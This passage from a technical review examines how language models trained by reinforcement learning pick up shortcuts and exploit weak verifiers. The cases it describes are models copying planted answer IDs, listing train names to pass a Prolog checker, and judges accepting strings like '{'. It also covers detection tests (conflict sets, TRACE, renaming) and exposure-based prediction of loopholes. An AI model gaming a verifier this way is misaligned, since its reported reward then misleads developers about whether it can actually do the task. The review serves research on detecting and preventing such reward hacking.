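where $p$ holds the main model's probabilities and $b$ the solver's. The loss is $-\log \hat{p}_y$, where $y$ is the correct answer. After training, they discard the solver and use the main model alone.

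This loss pushes the main model toward the correct answer with strength $1 - \hat{p}_y$. Suppose the main model gives equal probability to the greedy answer and the number one below it. On a target of 7, the solver gives the correct answer 80% probability, so the push is 0.2. On a target of 6, the solver gives it 20%, so the push is 0.8. Across all 20 targets, the pushes toward and away from the greedy rule cancel out, so the main model gains nothing by learning the rule.

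To test both methods, Clark and colleagues added an artificial clue to MNLI, a dataset like SNLI that covers several genres. They then measured accuracy on data with a random clue:

| Training method | Clue usually gives the label (%) | Clue rules out a label (%) | Clue's reliability varies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Weights of $1-b$ | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
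| Learned mixture | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Random clue in training | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Weighting did badly when the clue only ruled out one of the three labels. The solver then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. Weighting needs at least some examples on which the clue fails.

The product of experts did badly when the main model could detect where the clue was unreliable. The method assumes that, for a given label, the clue is independent of everything else in the example. In the third test, a marker in the text showed when the clue was random. The main model learned to counteract the solver in those cases, and gave the label suggested by the clue an average probability of 22.5% instead of an unbiased 33%. The learned mixture fixes much of this by multiplying $\log b$ by a factor that the main model sets for each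 example. In the coin task, the target's remainder would be a similar marker.

Neither method was consistently better on more realistic tests. With BERT on HANS, weighting raised accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2%, and the product of experts raised it to 67.9%. On reading-comprehension questions with misleading sentences added, the product of experts raised the score from 42.5 to 47.2, while weighting lowered it to 41.6. Clark and colleagues point out that their methods effectively reduce the training data, because the main model learns less from examples that the solver already gets right.

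The shortcut doesn't have to be known in advance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trains a weak model on the ordinary task, where it can pick up shortcuts on its own, then freezes it and uses it as the solver. With generated tasks, though, the weak model may learn the intended method on small instances, and the main model would then get less training signal to learn it there.

### What changes when the signal is a reward

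Filtering works in the same way under reinforcement learning, since the trainer simply never samples the deleted prompts. Weights need more care. Suppose the trainer multiplies all the rewards for one prompt by $w$. This also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage by $w$, so

$$\frac{w r_i - w\mu}{w\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

ignoring the tiny constant in the denominator. The weight has no effect. Subtracting $b(x)$ from every reward in the group wouldn't work either, because the mean would fall by the same amount. The trainer has to sample the prompt less often or multiply the advantage by $w$ after the division. In *Kimi k1.5*, the update subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so there a weight on the rewards would have an effect.

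*Kimi k1.5* also samples prompts in proportion to $1 - s$, where $s$ is the policy's own success rate on the prompt. Unlike the similar-looking solver weight, this reduces practice on everything the policy can already do, including problems it solves by proper reasoning. It also gives the most weight to prompts that the policy never solves, which may include some with wrong reference answers.

The product of experts is harder to carry over to reinforcement learning. A simple calculation suggests that the shortcut would return if one sampled final answers from the combined distribution $\hat{p}$, rewarded the correct ones and updated only the policy. Let $q$ be the probability that the combined distribution gives the correct answer. The loss used by Clark and colleagues pushes toward that answer with strength $1-q$, but a reward of 0 or 1 pushes with an average strength of $q(1-q)$.

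For an undecided policy in the coin task, $q$ is 0.8 on the 16 targets and 0.2 on the four conflicts, so $q(1-q)$ is 0.16 on both. The 16 targets push toward the greedy rule with a total strength of 2.56, and the conflicts push away from it with 0.64. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes 0.16 to 0.4 on every target, so the imbalance stays at four to one. Dividing $r_i - \mu$ by the mean reward instead would restore the original strength of $1-q$, at least in large groups. Sampling prompts with weights of $1-b$ is simpler, and here it balances the two sides.

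Wang and colleagues do combine a solver with GRPO, but they want the policy to imitate the solver. Their solvers play Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour well, and each move earns credit for how much closer it brings the game to a win. In their analysis, the best policy $\pi^*$ has the form

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{solver}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$ on the real task, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the solver. This is also a product, but here the solver's preferences become part of the trained policy. With the greedy coin solver as the teacher, it would teach the shortcut. Reversing the sign to penalise agreement with the greedy solver would be no better, because that would penalise the correct answer on 16 of the 20 targets.

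### Repairing the generator

Developers usually start by fixing the code that causes the artifact, such as RAVEN's code for building wrong options. New instances then don't have the artifact, so developers don't have to throw any away.

One way to repair the coin task is to choose with equal probability whether the next target will be a conflict, then draw a target of that kind. Another is to draw new coin values for each prompt. The table shows how often four simple rules give the right answer. The remainder rule is the one fitted to coins of 1, 3 and 4, and the rounding rule divides the target by the largest coin and rounds up.

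| Coins and targets | Greedy (%) | Greedy minus one (%) | Remainder rule (%) | Rounding rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4: all targets | 80 | 20 | 95 | 95 |
| 1, 3, 4: conflicts only | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1, 3, 4: equal mix | 50 | 50 | 97 | 97 |
| 1, 4, 5: all targets | 75 | 10 | 55 | 85 |
| 1, 5, 10: all targets | 100 | 0 | 75 | 30 |

New coins alone would not solve the problem. If the generator used these three sets equally often and drew targets from 1 to 20, the greedy rule would be right on 85% of prompts, more than before, because it never fails with coins of 1, 5 and 10. The generator also has to balance targets where the greedy rule fails against targets where it works.

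If the generator uses only these three coin sets, a shortcut remains even after both repairs. In an equal mix of their conflicts and other targets, the rounding rule is right about 82% of the time. It gets every conflict right because each correct answer happens to be the smallest number of coins that could possibly reach the target. A developer who re-ran only the greedy solver would see 50% accuracy and think the generator was fixed. They would need to re-run every solver and add more varied coin sets, including some where the best answer uses more coins than the rounding rule predicts.

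Some repairs, such as balancing the rule count in SimpleLogic, take much longer. If a repair would take too long, weighting is a reasonable substitute. Filtering makes sense when the affected instances are few and easy to identify.

### What filtering can damage

Filtering can change a dataset in ways other than removing the shortcut. Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering with AFLite, which suggests that AFLite also removed examples that were simply easy. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge this, but their HANS results show that the filtered data can still train a better model. Before relying on a filter, a developer can train one model on the filtered instances and another on a random subset of the same size, then test both on instances from a modified generator.

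Filtering out the instances the solver gets right also raises the share of wrong reference answers. Suppose 1% of instances have a wrong reference answer, and the solver matches the reference on 80% of the other instances but on none of the faulty ones. After filtering, the faulty instances make up almost 5% of the data. Checking the remaining answers with an exact algorithm would catch them, and for many generated tasks this takes little compute.

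The filter might also find only instances that are hard for one particular model. The SNLI results partly support this concern. When BERT supplied the vectors for AFLite, BERT scored 61.8% on the filtered data, but the stronger RoBERTa scored 71.4%. When RoBERTa supplied them, both models did worse, at 57.0% for BERT and 62.6% for RoBERTa. So the filtered instances weren't hard only for the model that supplied the vectors, but a stronger model could still use clues that a weaker filter had missed.

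Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the longer-term result as an arms race. Early models scored 47% on HellaSwag, a successor to SWAG built with a similar filter, and later ones reached 93%. On WinoGrande, scores rose from 79% to 90%. Better reasoning could explain some of the gains, so the scores alone don't show that the later models found new shortcuts. One precaution is to keep a different kind of solver out of the filtering and run it only on the finished data.

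Filtering can also remove the easy instances that a weak policy needs at first. *Kimi k1.5* starts with easier problems because an untrained policy rarely solves hard ones, so training on them wastes computation. Zeng and colleagues' system starts each generator at its lowest difficulty. When they instead trained a model on sorting and on multiplication with difficulties drawn from the whole range of 0 to 100, only a small share of the prompts were useful, and the model did worse.

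But a policy can also learn the shortcut from easy instances. The greedy coin rule is right on every target from 1 to 5. If each difficulty level added one target, a policy using that rule would pass the first five levels and then fail at 6. If none of its sampled responses gave 3 and 3, GRPO would have no correct answer to reinforce.

The developer can avoid much of this by looking for easy targets that the greedy rule gets wrong. Making 6 takes only two coins, so it can come early in training, together with targets that the greedy rule gets right. Filtering each difficulty level separately, and always keeping some instances from each, would also preserve the early steps.

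### Can a developer balance every feature?

Balancing single words across labels still leaves misleading word pairs, as Schwartz and Stanovsky warn. In their small example, the reviews "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the four pairs without learning how "not" changes meaning. It would then wrongly label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

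Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn, as with the XOR function. The coin task has the same limit because the coins and the target together determine the answer, so making the full prompt uninformative would make the answers wrong. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing could remove every misleading correlation while keeping the task learnable, and whether an algorithm could find it.

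They also argue that perfect balance would be undesirable for language. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model should be able to assume this when the text doesn't say otherwise. This objection is weaker for generated puzzles. If the greedy rule is right on 80% of targets, that depends on the coins the developer chose and isn't knowledge about the world that a model needs to keep.

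Partial balance is still useful, and Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that it can improve generalisation. The developer of a generated task can aim for each simple rule they can think of to earn clearly less reward than the intended method at every difficulty level, which is a more modest goal than balancing every feature. In the coin task, that means varying the coins and targets until the greedy, remainder and rounding rules all fail often enough that a policy gets more reward by comparing combinations of coins.

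## Do trained models take the shortcuts, and how can one tell?

Repairing a generator removes only the shortcuts its developer thought to test, so it is worth checking what a model learned from it. Suppose a policy trained on the coin task gets 85% of the targets right. It may be comparing combinations of coins and making occasional mistakes, or it may, about half the time, be taking the largest coin that fits. One can often tell which from its answers on the greedy rule's conflict set, but not from its average score.

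### Testing a model where the rule fails

Let $u$ be the share of responses in which the policy uses the greedy rule, and $r$ its accuracy when it reasons instead. On targets where the greedy rule works, the policy's accuracy is $u + (1-u)r$. On the conflict set it is only $(1-u)r$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$[u + (1-u)r] - (1-u)r = u,$$

so the gap between the two accuracies estimates how often the policy uses the rule.

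With $u = 0.5$ and $r = 0.9$, the policy gets 95% of the ordinary targets and 45% of the conflicts right. Conflicts make up a fifth of the targets, so its average is 85%. A policy that never uses the rule and reasons correctly 85% of the time gets the same average reward.

Average reward can rise while a policy stops reasoning. If a policy starts out reasoning with 60% accuracy and ends up always using the greedy rule, its reward rises from 60% to 80%, but its accuracy on the conflict set falls from 60% to zero.

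The subtraction assumes that reasoning works equally well on both kinds of target, but it often doesn't. In the re-scoring of JustLogic, for example, much of the drop came from a change in the mix of labels. The developer therefore needs a comparison, such as the same model before training or a copy trained on a repaired generator. If the gap was 10 points before training and 50 after, difficulty may well explain the first 10 points but probably not the other 40.

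Counting how often the policy gives the greedy rule's wrong answer also helps. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, that answer is only one too high, so a model that reasons carelessly might also give it. Coins of 1, 10 and 25 with a target of 30 make a better test, because the greedy rule gives six coins when the correct answer is three, and few ordinary slips would produce a six.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, ran a test of this kind on a shortcut they had planted. They put the correct answer to each maths problem in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number, and trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning. They then replaced the ID with a wrong number. A 3-billion-parameter model had learned to copy the ID and failed when it was wrong or missing.

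Failing with a wrong ID shows that the model relies on the ID, though it may still be able to solve the problem. Failing with no ID suggests that it can't solve the problem, or at least no longer works it out.

This experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model a shortcut that always works. It gives little evidence about how often models find the less reliable clues that generators leave by accident, partly because Wang and colleagues kept training each model until it earned more reward than a comparison model trained without the clue.

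### Cutting the written reasoning short

Developers can build a conflict set only if they already know the rule. Wang and colleagues propose a second test, called TRACE, that doesn't require knowing it. They cut off a response's reasoning at various percentages of its length and make the model answer immediately. In maths, they sample five answers at each cut and average the rewards. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of reasoning kept.

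Suppose the forced answers score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 when the model keeps 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. The area under straight lines joining these points is about 0.28. A model that copies the answer from the prompt might score 0.8 with no reasoning and 1 at every later cut, for an area of about 0.98. Wang and colleagues flag a response if its area is above the average for the model before training.

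On the maths problems with planted IDs, TRACE came close to a perfect F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A 72-billion-parameter language model that checked the full reasoning for signs of cheating levelled off at about 0.7. On programming problems with a planted solution, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model doing the same check scored below 0.1. The length of the reasoning did not help detect copying, because models that copied wrote about as much as models that didn't.

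But a model can also answer correctly, early or immediately, by doing the intended reasoning internally. The threshold doesn't rule this out, because a model that gets better at mental arithmetic will also score above its starting point. Wang and colleagues could confirm their flags by changing the planted clue, but someone testing an ordinary generator would have to guess the rule from the flagged responses and then build a conflict set for it. TRACE also requires the model to write some reasoning that can be cut short, and one small model had stopped writing any.

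Yu and colleagues used a similar measure on 40 generated tasks from Reasoning Gym. They compared how likely a model was to give its final answer after part of its reasoning and after all of it. A larger average difference means the reasoning matters more. During RLVR on a 3-billion-parameter model, the measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

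Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer directly. On tasks where the written reasoning had come to matter little and explain little, this worked about as well as training with written reasoning, or better. The written reasoning was therefore mostly unnecessary on those tasks, but that alone doesn't show that the model had found a shortcut. They suspect shortcuts in the matrix task, `manipulate_matrix`. A conflict set would test this more directly, but building one would require first working out what the shortcut is.

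### Renaming the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of RLVR with a weak verifier, using generated train puzzles from *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025). The generator chooses a hidden rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". It then draws random trains, labels them with the rule, and discards surplus ones until it has the right number going each way. The model receives each train's cars and direction, and has to write the shortest rule that separates the two groups. The puzzles have 20 difficulty levels.

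The rule has to be in Prolog, a logic programming language, so the verifier can run it. The verifier accepts an answer if it labels all the eastbound trains in the puzzle as eastbound and none of the westbound ones. This check is sensible because a correct rule can be written in many ways, but a model can also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a rule. Such a list exploits a verifier loophole rather than taking a shortcut, because the prompt asks for a rule and a list is a wrong answer.

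To detect these lists, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car, leave colours and other properties unchanged, and test the same answer again. A rule such as "has a red car" still works, but a list of the old names fails. They count an answer as exploiting the loophole if it passes before the renaming and fails after it. The test uses only the final answer, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

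Each model answered 1,000 puzzles once. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini at three reasoning-effort settings. An answer counts as correct only if it still holds after the renaming.

| Effort | Correct, levels 11–15 (%) | Correct, levels 16–20 (%) | Lists, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 50 | 23 | 32 |
| High | 74 | 44 | 84 |

More effort produced more lists, but also many more correct rules. Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation goes into finding and exploiting the loophole. A simpler possibility is that a model at higher effort checks its rule against the trains, finds that the rule fails, and submits a list that passes instead. At low effort, it might submit the faulty rule.

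The lists also came mostly from hard puzzles. Across all models, 40 were at levels 1–10 and 458 at levels 11–20. (The paper's detailed counts add up to 41 and 459, and to 83 for GPT-5-mini at high effort.) GPT-5-nano, a small model, produced 368 of the lists, but the pattern remains without it, with 4 lists at levels 1–10 and 128 at levels 11–20.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the lists, because GPT-4o solved only 1% of the puzzles at the hardest levels and never submitted a list. Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to RLVR, because no model they classify as trained without it produced a list. But they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, which weakens the comparison. Two Olmo 3 models known to have had RLVR also produced no lists, though Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, produced 13.

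The training experiment is better evidence. Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model were trained on the puzzles for about 500 steps. The only difference was that one earned reward from the ordinary verifier and the other from a verifier that renamed the trains first. Both verifiers scored both models throughout training, with a maximum reward of 10.

Under the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. Someone watching only the training reward would have seen steady progress. Under the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

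This shows quite directly that training with a weak verifier can lead a model to exploit it, but the result covers only one model, one kind of puzzle and one run per verifier. The renaming test is also narrower than a conflict set. It detects answers that depend on names, but it would miss the rule-count shortcut in SimpleLogic, because renaming the adjectives doesn't change the number of rules.

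### Stress tests on maths problems

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind JustLogic, studied problems written by people in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and then changed the test. They first showed that an ordinary test can reveal little. On MATH, a dataset of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% after training on the training problems and 74.4% after training on the test problems.

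They then trained five copies of the model, each on one difficulty level. Averaged over all levels, the copies scored between 78.6% and 80.1%. On the hardest level, the copy trained on the easiest problems scored 52.0%, the same as before training, while the copy trained on the hardest scored 64.0%. Some of that 12-point difference may come from memorisation, because at its own level each copy was tested on the problems it had trained on. Still, the average alone would not have shown that training on the easiest problems failed to improve the score on the hardest.

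In another test, Chen and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on problems increasingly unlike them. The trained model scored 17.5 points higher than the untrained model on the most similar problems and 2.5 points lower on the least similar. They conclude that narrow training can do harm, but each group had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems and could easily be chance. The evidence that the gain shrinks on less similar problems is much stronger.

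Their third test is the closest to a conflict set. They replaced a mathematical rule in each problem with an invented one, such as a different order of operations, so that the familiar method gave the wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. In the example they describe, the model used the usual order of operations instead of the new rule.

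This looks like a habit overriding the instructions. The habit may come from ordinary mathematics in the pretraining data, and the altered problems may also be harder for anyone. Chen and colleagues don't report how the models did on these problems before reinforcement learning, so the test can't show that reinforcement learning made the habit stronger.

### Game-playing agents on easier games

Reinforcement learning produced shortcuts long before RLVR. In the video game Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's height from that paddle. Researchers found that trained agents did this. Maps of the image regions that influenced one agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent appeared to be using the right information.

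Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on altered Atari games. In their version of Pong, the ball behaves as before, but the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent, so the opponent's paddle no longer reveals where the ball is. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars.

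Most of the changes make the games easier or leave their difficulty about the same, so added difficulty usually can't explain a lower score. Around 130 people each practised one of 15 games, then played the original and an altered version. They did better on the altered version in 13 of the games, slightly worse in one and clearly worse in another. The agents usually did much worse on the altered versions. Even IMPALA, which coped best among the standard agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

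Delfosse and colleagues take these drops as evidence that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The case is strong for Pong, where the clue is known and the altered game removes it. In other games, the unfamiliar picture may have confused the agent instead. Colour changes barely affected agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels, which suggests that some of the failures came from problems with vision. But these agents still did badly on many games where the rules had changed.

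These agents were also small networks that learned each game from scratch. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge and several possible approaches to a problem, so it may depend less on the first clue it finds. The useful lesson for generated tasks is to test on easier instances. For example, a maze with every wall removed should be trivial for a model that has learned to find paths.

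### Right answers by questionable methods

Current language models sometimes reach correct answers without a proper derivation. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from eleven models. They asked a panel of language models whether each solution replaced an essential step with guessing, searching or a similar shortcut. The panel flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of each model's correct answers. Among all solutions, correct or not, it flagged 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

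The panel agreed with human experts about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the solutions that experts considered hacked and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds. That is reasonable where hacking is common, but with these error rates the panel would flag more solutions than were actually hacked whenever the true share was below about 30%. The false-alarm rate must be much lower on easy problems, where the panel flagged almost nothing. Still, it's hard to say whether a figure like 8.2% is too high or too low.

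The definition also covers more than shortcuts in the sense used here. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model took the sixth root, searched for primes nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. This method would work for any such number, and a match proves the answer because every number has only one prime factorisation. Ren and colleagues still call it a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. Other cases, such as recalling a formula and checking it against one condition, fit the narrower sense much better.

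A different experiment depends less on the panel. Ren and colleagues told three strong models not to use these methods and allowed them to give up. As the instructions became stricter, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy came from answers that the panel had flagged.

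Any link to reinforcement learning is a conjecture, because the study compares finished models that differ in many ways besides their use of RLVR. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini were flagged less often than older ones. The same was true of Claude Opus until the latest version, which was flagged more often than the one before it. If anything, this suggests that some recent training reduces the behaviour.

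### An experiment that found little harm

The best evidence against alarm is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the comparison of ordinary and hardened tests for programming problems. Its main question, sample size and success threshold were fixed before the results existed, which makes it harder to cherry-pick a convenient finding.

Each run of the experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems for 400 steps of GRPO. Five runs used the problems' original tests, about three per problem, and five used about 105 automatically generated tests instead. The problems, random seeds and settings were the same in both groups. The trained models then attempted 292 other problems, scored with the larger kind of test suite.

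The models trained on the hardened tests did better by only 0.20 percentage points. The 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that the study had set in advance as the limit for a negligible effect. But the models trained on the ordinary tests received 8.37 points more reward during training, so the weak tests made training look more successful while doing little measurable harm to the models.

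The model could have learned bad habits during training. In about 12% of the GRPO groups where at least one program passed the ordinary tests, every passing program failed the stricter ones, so all the positive advantage went to incorrect programs. But the share of such groups didn't grow during training. The untrained model already produced most of the same characteristic wrong outputs, which suggests that training rewarded existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones.

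Two other small models gave similar overall results. A follow-up trained both for 800 steps, with three runs for each kind of test, and again found no growth. For one of them, the experiment was too small to be convincing because it had roughly a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

This result is compatible with the one from the train puzzles. The two experiments used different model sizes and tasks, and the gap in the train experiment only appeared after about 250 steps. A more important difference may be that listing the trains works on every train puzzle, so each success makes the model more likely to use the same trick again. A weak test suite accepts only particular mistakes on particular problems. In the largest recurring case, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different from one another, and learning to write any of them wouldn't help much on other problems.

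Generator artifacts are probably more like the train puzzles in this respect, because one program leaves the same clue in many instances. A direct test would train one model on a generator with a known artifact and another on a repaired version, then compare them on the conflict set. The test with planted IDs was similar, but those IDs always indicated the correct answer, while an accidental clue may do so only 70% or 80% of the time.

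## Can a check before training predict which shortcut is learned?

A baseline solver's score doesn't show how often a policy will try the rule, and GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples.

Suppose each training step produces 256 responses. One rule is right 90% of the time, but the untrained policy uses it in only 0.1% of its responses, so responses using it receive about 0.2 rewards per step. Another rule is right only 40% of the time, but the policy uses it in 5% of its responses, which receive about 5 rewards per step. A developer who ranked the rules by solver accuracy would worry more about the first, although the second leads to more than 20 times as many rewards.

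Exposure combines the two numbers. Let $p$ be a behaviour's propensity, meaning how often the policy produces it before training, and let $a$ be the rate at which the verifier rewards it. The exposure is $p \times a$, and a step with $N$ responses yields on average

$$N \times p \times a$$

rewarded examples of the behaviour. The exposures below are all in this per-step form.

Researchers have tested exposure mainly on verifier loopholes, so the results need some translation before they apply to shortcuts.

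### Predicting the first loophole

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, using a second language model to judge whether its answers matched the reference answers. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense. One judge in the study accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%.

They collected 14 patterns of this kind and measured each one's acceptance rate and propensity before training. For the acceptance rate, they submitted each pattern as the answer to 471 problems and counted how often the judge accepted it. For the propensity, they sampled the starting policy 16 times on each of 250 problems and counted how often each pattern appeared.

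Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses contained one of these patterns, so even if a judge had accepted them all, the total exposure would have been below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, regardless of how readily the judges accepted each pattern.

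The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps and used seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of accepted wrong answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In five runs it had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity.

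Ten more runs tested predictions that the researchers had recorded before training. In six runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, chosen so that exposure favoured one and either acceptance rate or propensity favoured the other. In the other four, a filter rejected one pattern outright, as a developer might patch a known loophole. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first.

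| Measure | Main runs (of 12) | Two-pattern runs (of 6) | Filtered runs (of 4) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0.974 |
| Acceptance rate | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.847 |

The last column covers the 24 runs with the four main judges. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is chance. Exposure's lead over acceptance rate looks small here, probably because many patterns had an acceptance rate at or near zero and are easy to rule out with either measure. Exposure did much better than acceptance rate at the harder task of choosing among the patterns that a judge does accept.

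The 12 main runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they aren't 12 independent tests. If each starting policy is counted once and the two-pattern runs are included, exposure correctly predicted the learned shortcut for all nine policies, propensity for four and acceptance rate for two.

Exposure also gave a rough idea of the timing. No pattern in the main runs took off with an exposure below 1.92. For the first exploited patterns, the step $t$ at which exploitation began was approximately

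$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}},$$

where $x$ is the exposure. If this fit applied to the two rules in the opening example, the 40% rule would take off at about step 52 and the 90% rule at nearly step 1,300. The second number is a large extrapolation from 300-step runs. Even within the range of the fit, the six two-pattern runs reached exploitation at only 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

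Lyu and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the original policy solved them in eight attempts. They counted a problem as hard if the policy solved it once or twice, and easy if it solved it five to seven times. They then compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether they used the hard or the easy problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

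This is consistent with GRPO giving rare successes a larger advantage. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Rejected responses also matter, because their advantages are negative. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of all responses and a share $a$ of those with a given pattern, a rare pattern has an average advantage of about

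$$\frac{a - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

A pattern that the judge accepts half the time has an average advantage of +0.75 when $q$ is 20%, but −0.31 when $q$ is 65%. So training can make a pattern less common even when it is often rewarded.

Lyu and colleagues multiply this average by the propensity to get the expected-advantage score. The score predicted the first exploited pattern as often as exposure did, and its AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.993. Most of the improvement came from easy problems, where some patterns had high exposure but never spread. This was a secondary analysis, and the hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

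### Later takeovers and missing propensity

Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In six runs, the policy later began to exploit a second pattern, and in all six the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first.

The average-advantage formula explains why. At the start, the judge accepts few responses, so several patterns can become more common, and the one that earns rewards fastest usually becomes dominant. Once that pattern appears in most responses, $q$ is close to the pattern's acceptance rate, so another pattern can gain only if it has a higher acceptance rate and the policy still produces it. In one run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the responses, and the first pattern remained dominant.

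Acceptance rate may therefore matter more in a long training run than the results on first exploits suggest. A developer who patches only the loophole with the highest exposure may gain little. When Lyu and colleagues filtered out the pattern that the model had come to exploit in one of the main runs, the model began exploiting another pattern only 10 or 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting the original.

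The artificial seeding is a bigger limitation. Without it, the policy exploited nothing, even in three runs with the most vulnerable judge. The seeded patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs. So the study shows that exposure can rank known patterns that a small policy already produces. It gives little evidence about how policies start producing new ones, or about larger models, which may find exploits that nobody has listed.

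### Mistakes that earn reward on many prompts

Two loopholes can be equally common in a policy's responses but spread differently, depending on whether the same mistake works on other prompts. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a tiny network with about 100,000 parameters that learned to multiply single digits. The task had 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly.

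The verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer for each problem, and the experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, wrong answers fell from about 13% to 2.5% of rewarded answers during training. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, its share ended at 16%, and the network's true accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%.

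This happens because every problem updates the same weights. Training on a problem where the wrong answer passes tends to make that answer more likely on other problems too, and training on one where it fails tends to make it less likely. Roughly, the answer becomes more common if the share of problems where it passes exceeds the network's overall pass rate. Problems on which the network often gives that answer are weighted more heavily in this share. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer stopped mattering.

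They also varied how many wrong answers the verifier accepted per problem. Sharing explained 43% of the variation in how far training shifted the network towards or away from the accepted wrong answers, while the verifier's error rate explained 12%.

This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' finding that the acceptance rate matters, because the two studies measure different things. The acceptance rate of "{" is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that string, which is almost exactly what Li and colleagues mean by sharing. Li and colleagues' error rate is based on how many different wrong answers work on each problem. Both studies suggest that a single mistake that works on almost every problem is more dangerous than many mistakes that each work on only one.

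The kind of wrong answer removed also matters when repairing a task. Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed equally many accepted wrong answers. The first removed an answer that was accepted on every problem, and the second removed answers specific to each problem. True accuracy was higher with the first patch, by 8 points at the learning rate they would normally have chosen and by 38 points at a higher one.

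The exact numbers depend heavily on the random seed and the learning rate. With the same wrong answer accepted everywhere, the final share of wrong answers ranged from 2% to 56% across ten seeds, and at some learning rates even an unshared wrong answer spread. Li and colleagues had also planted the wrong answers in the network's earlier training. They suggest that a lack of shared wrong answers could explain why the preregistered comparison of programming tests found so little harm, but they haven't tested this on language models.

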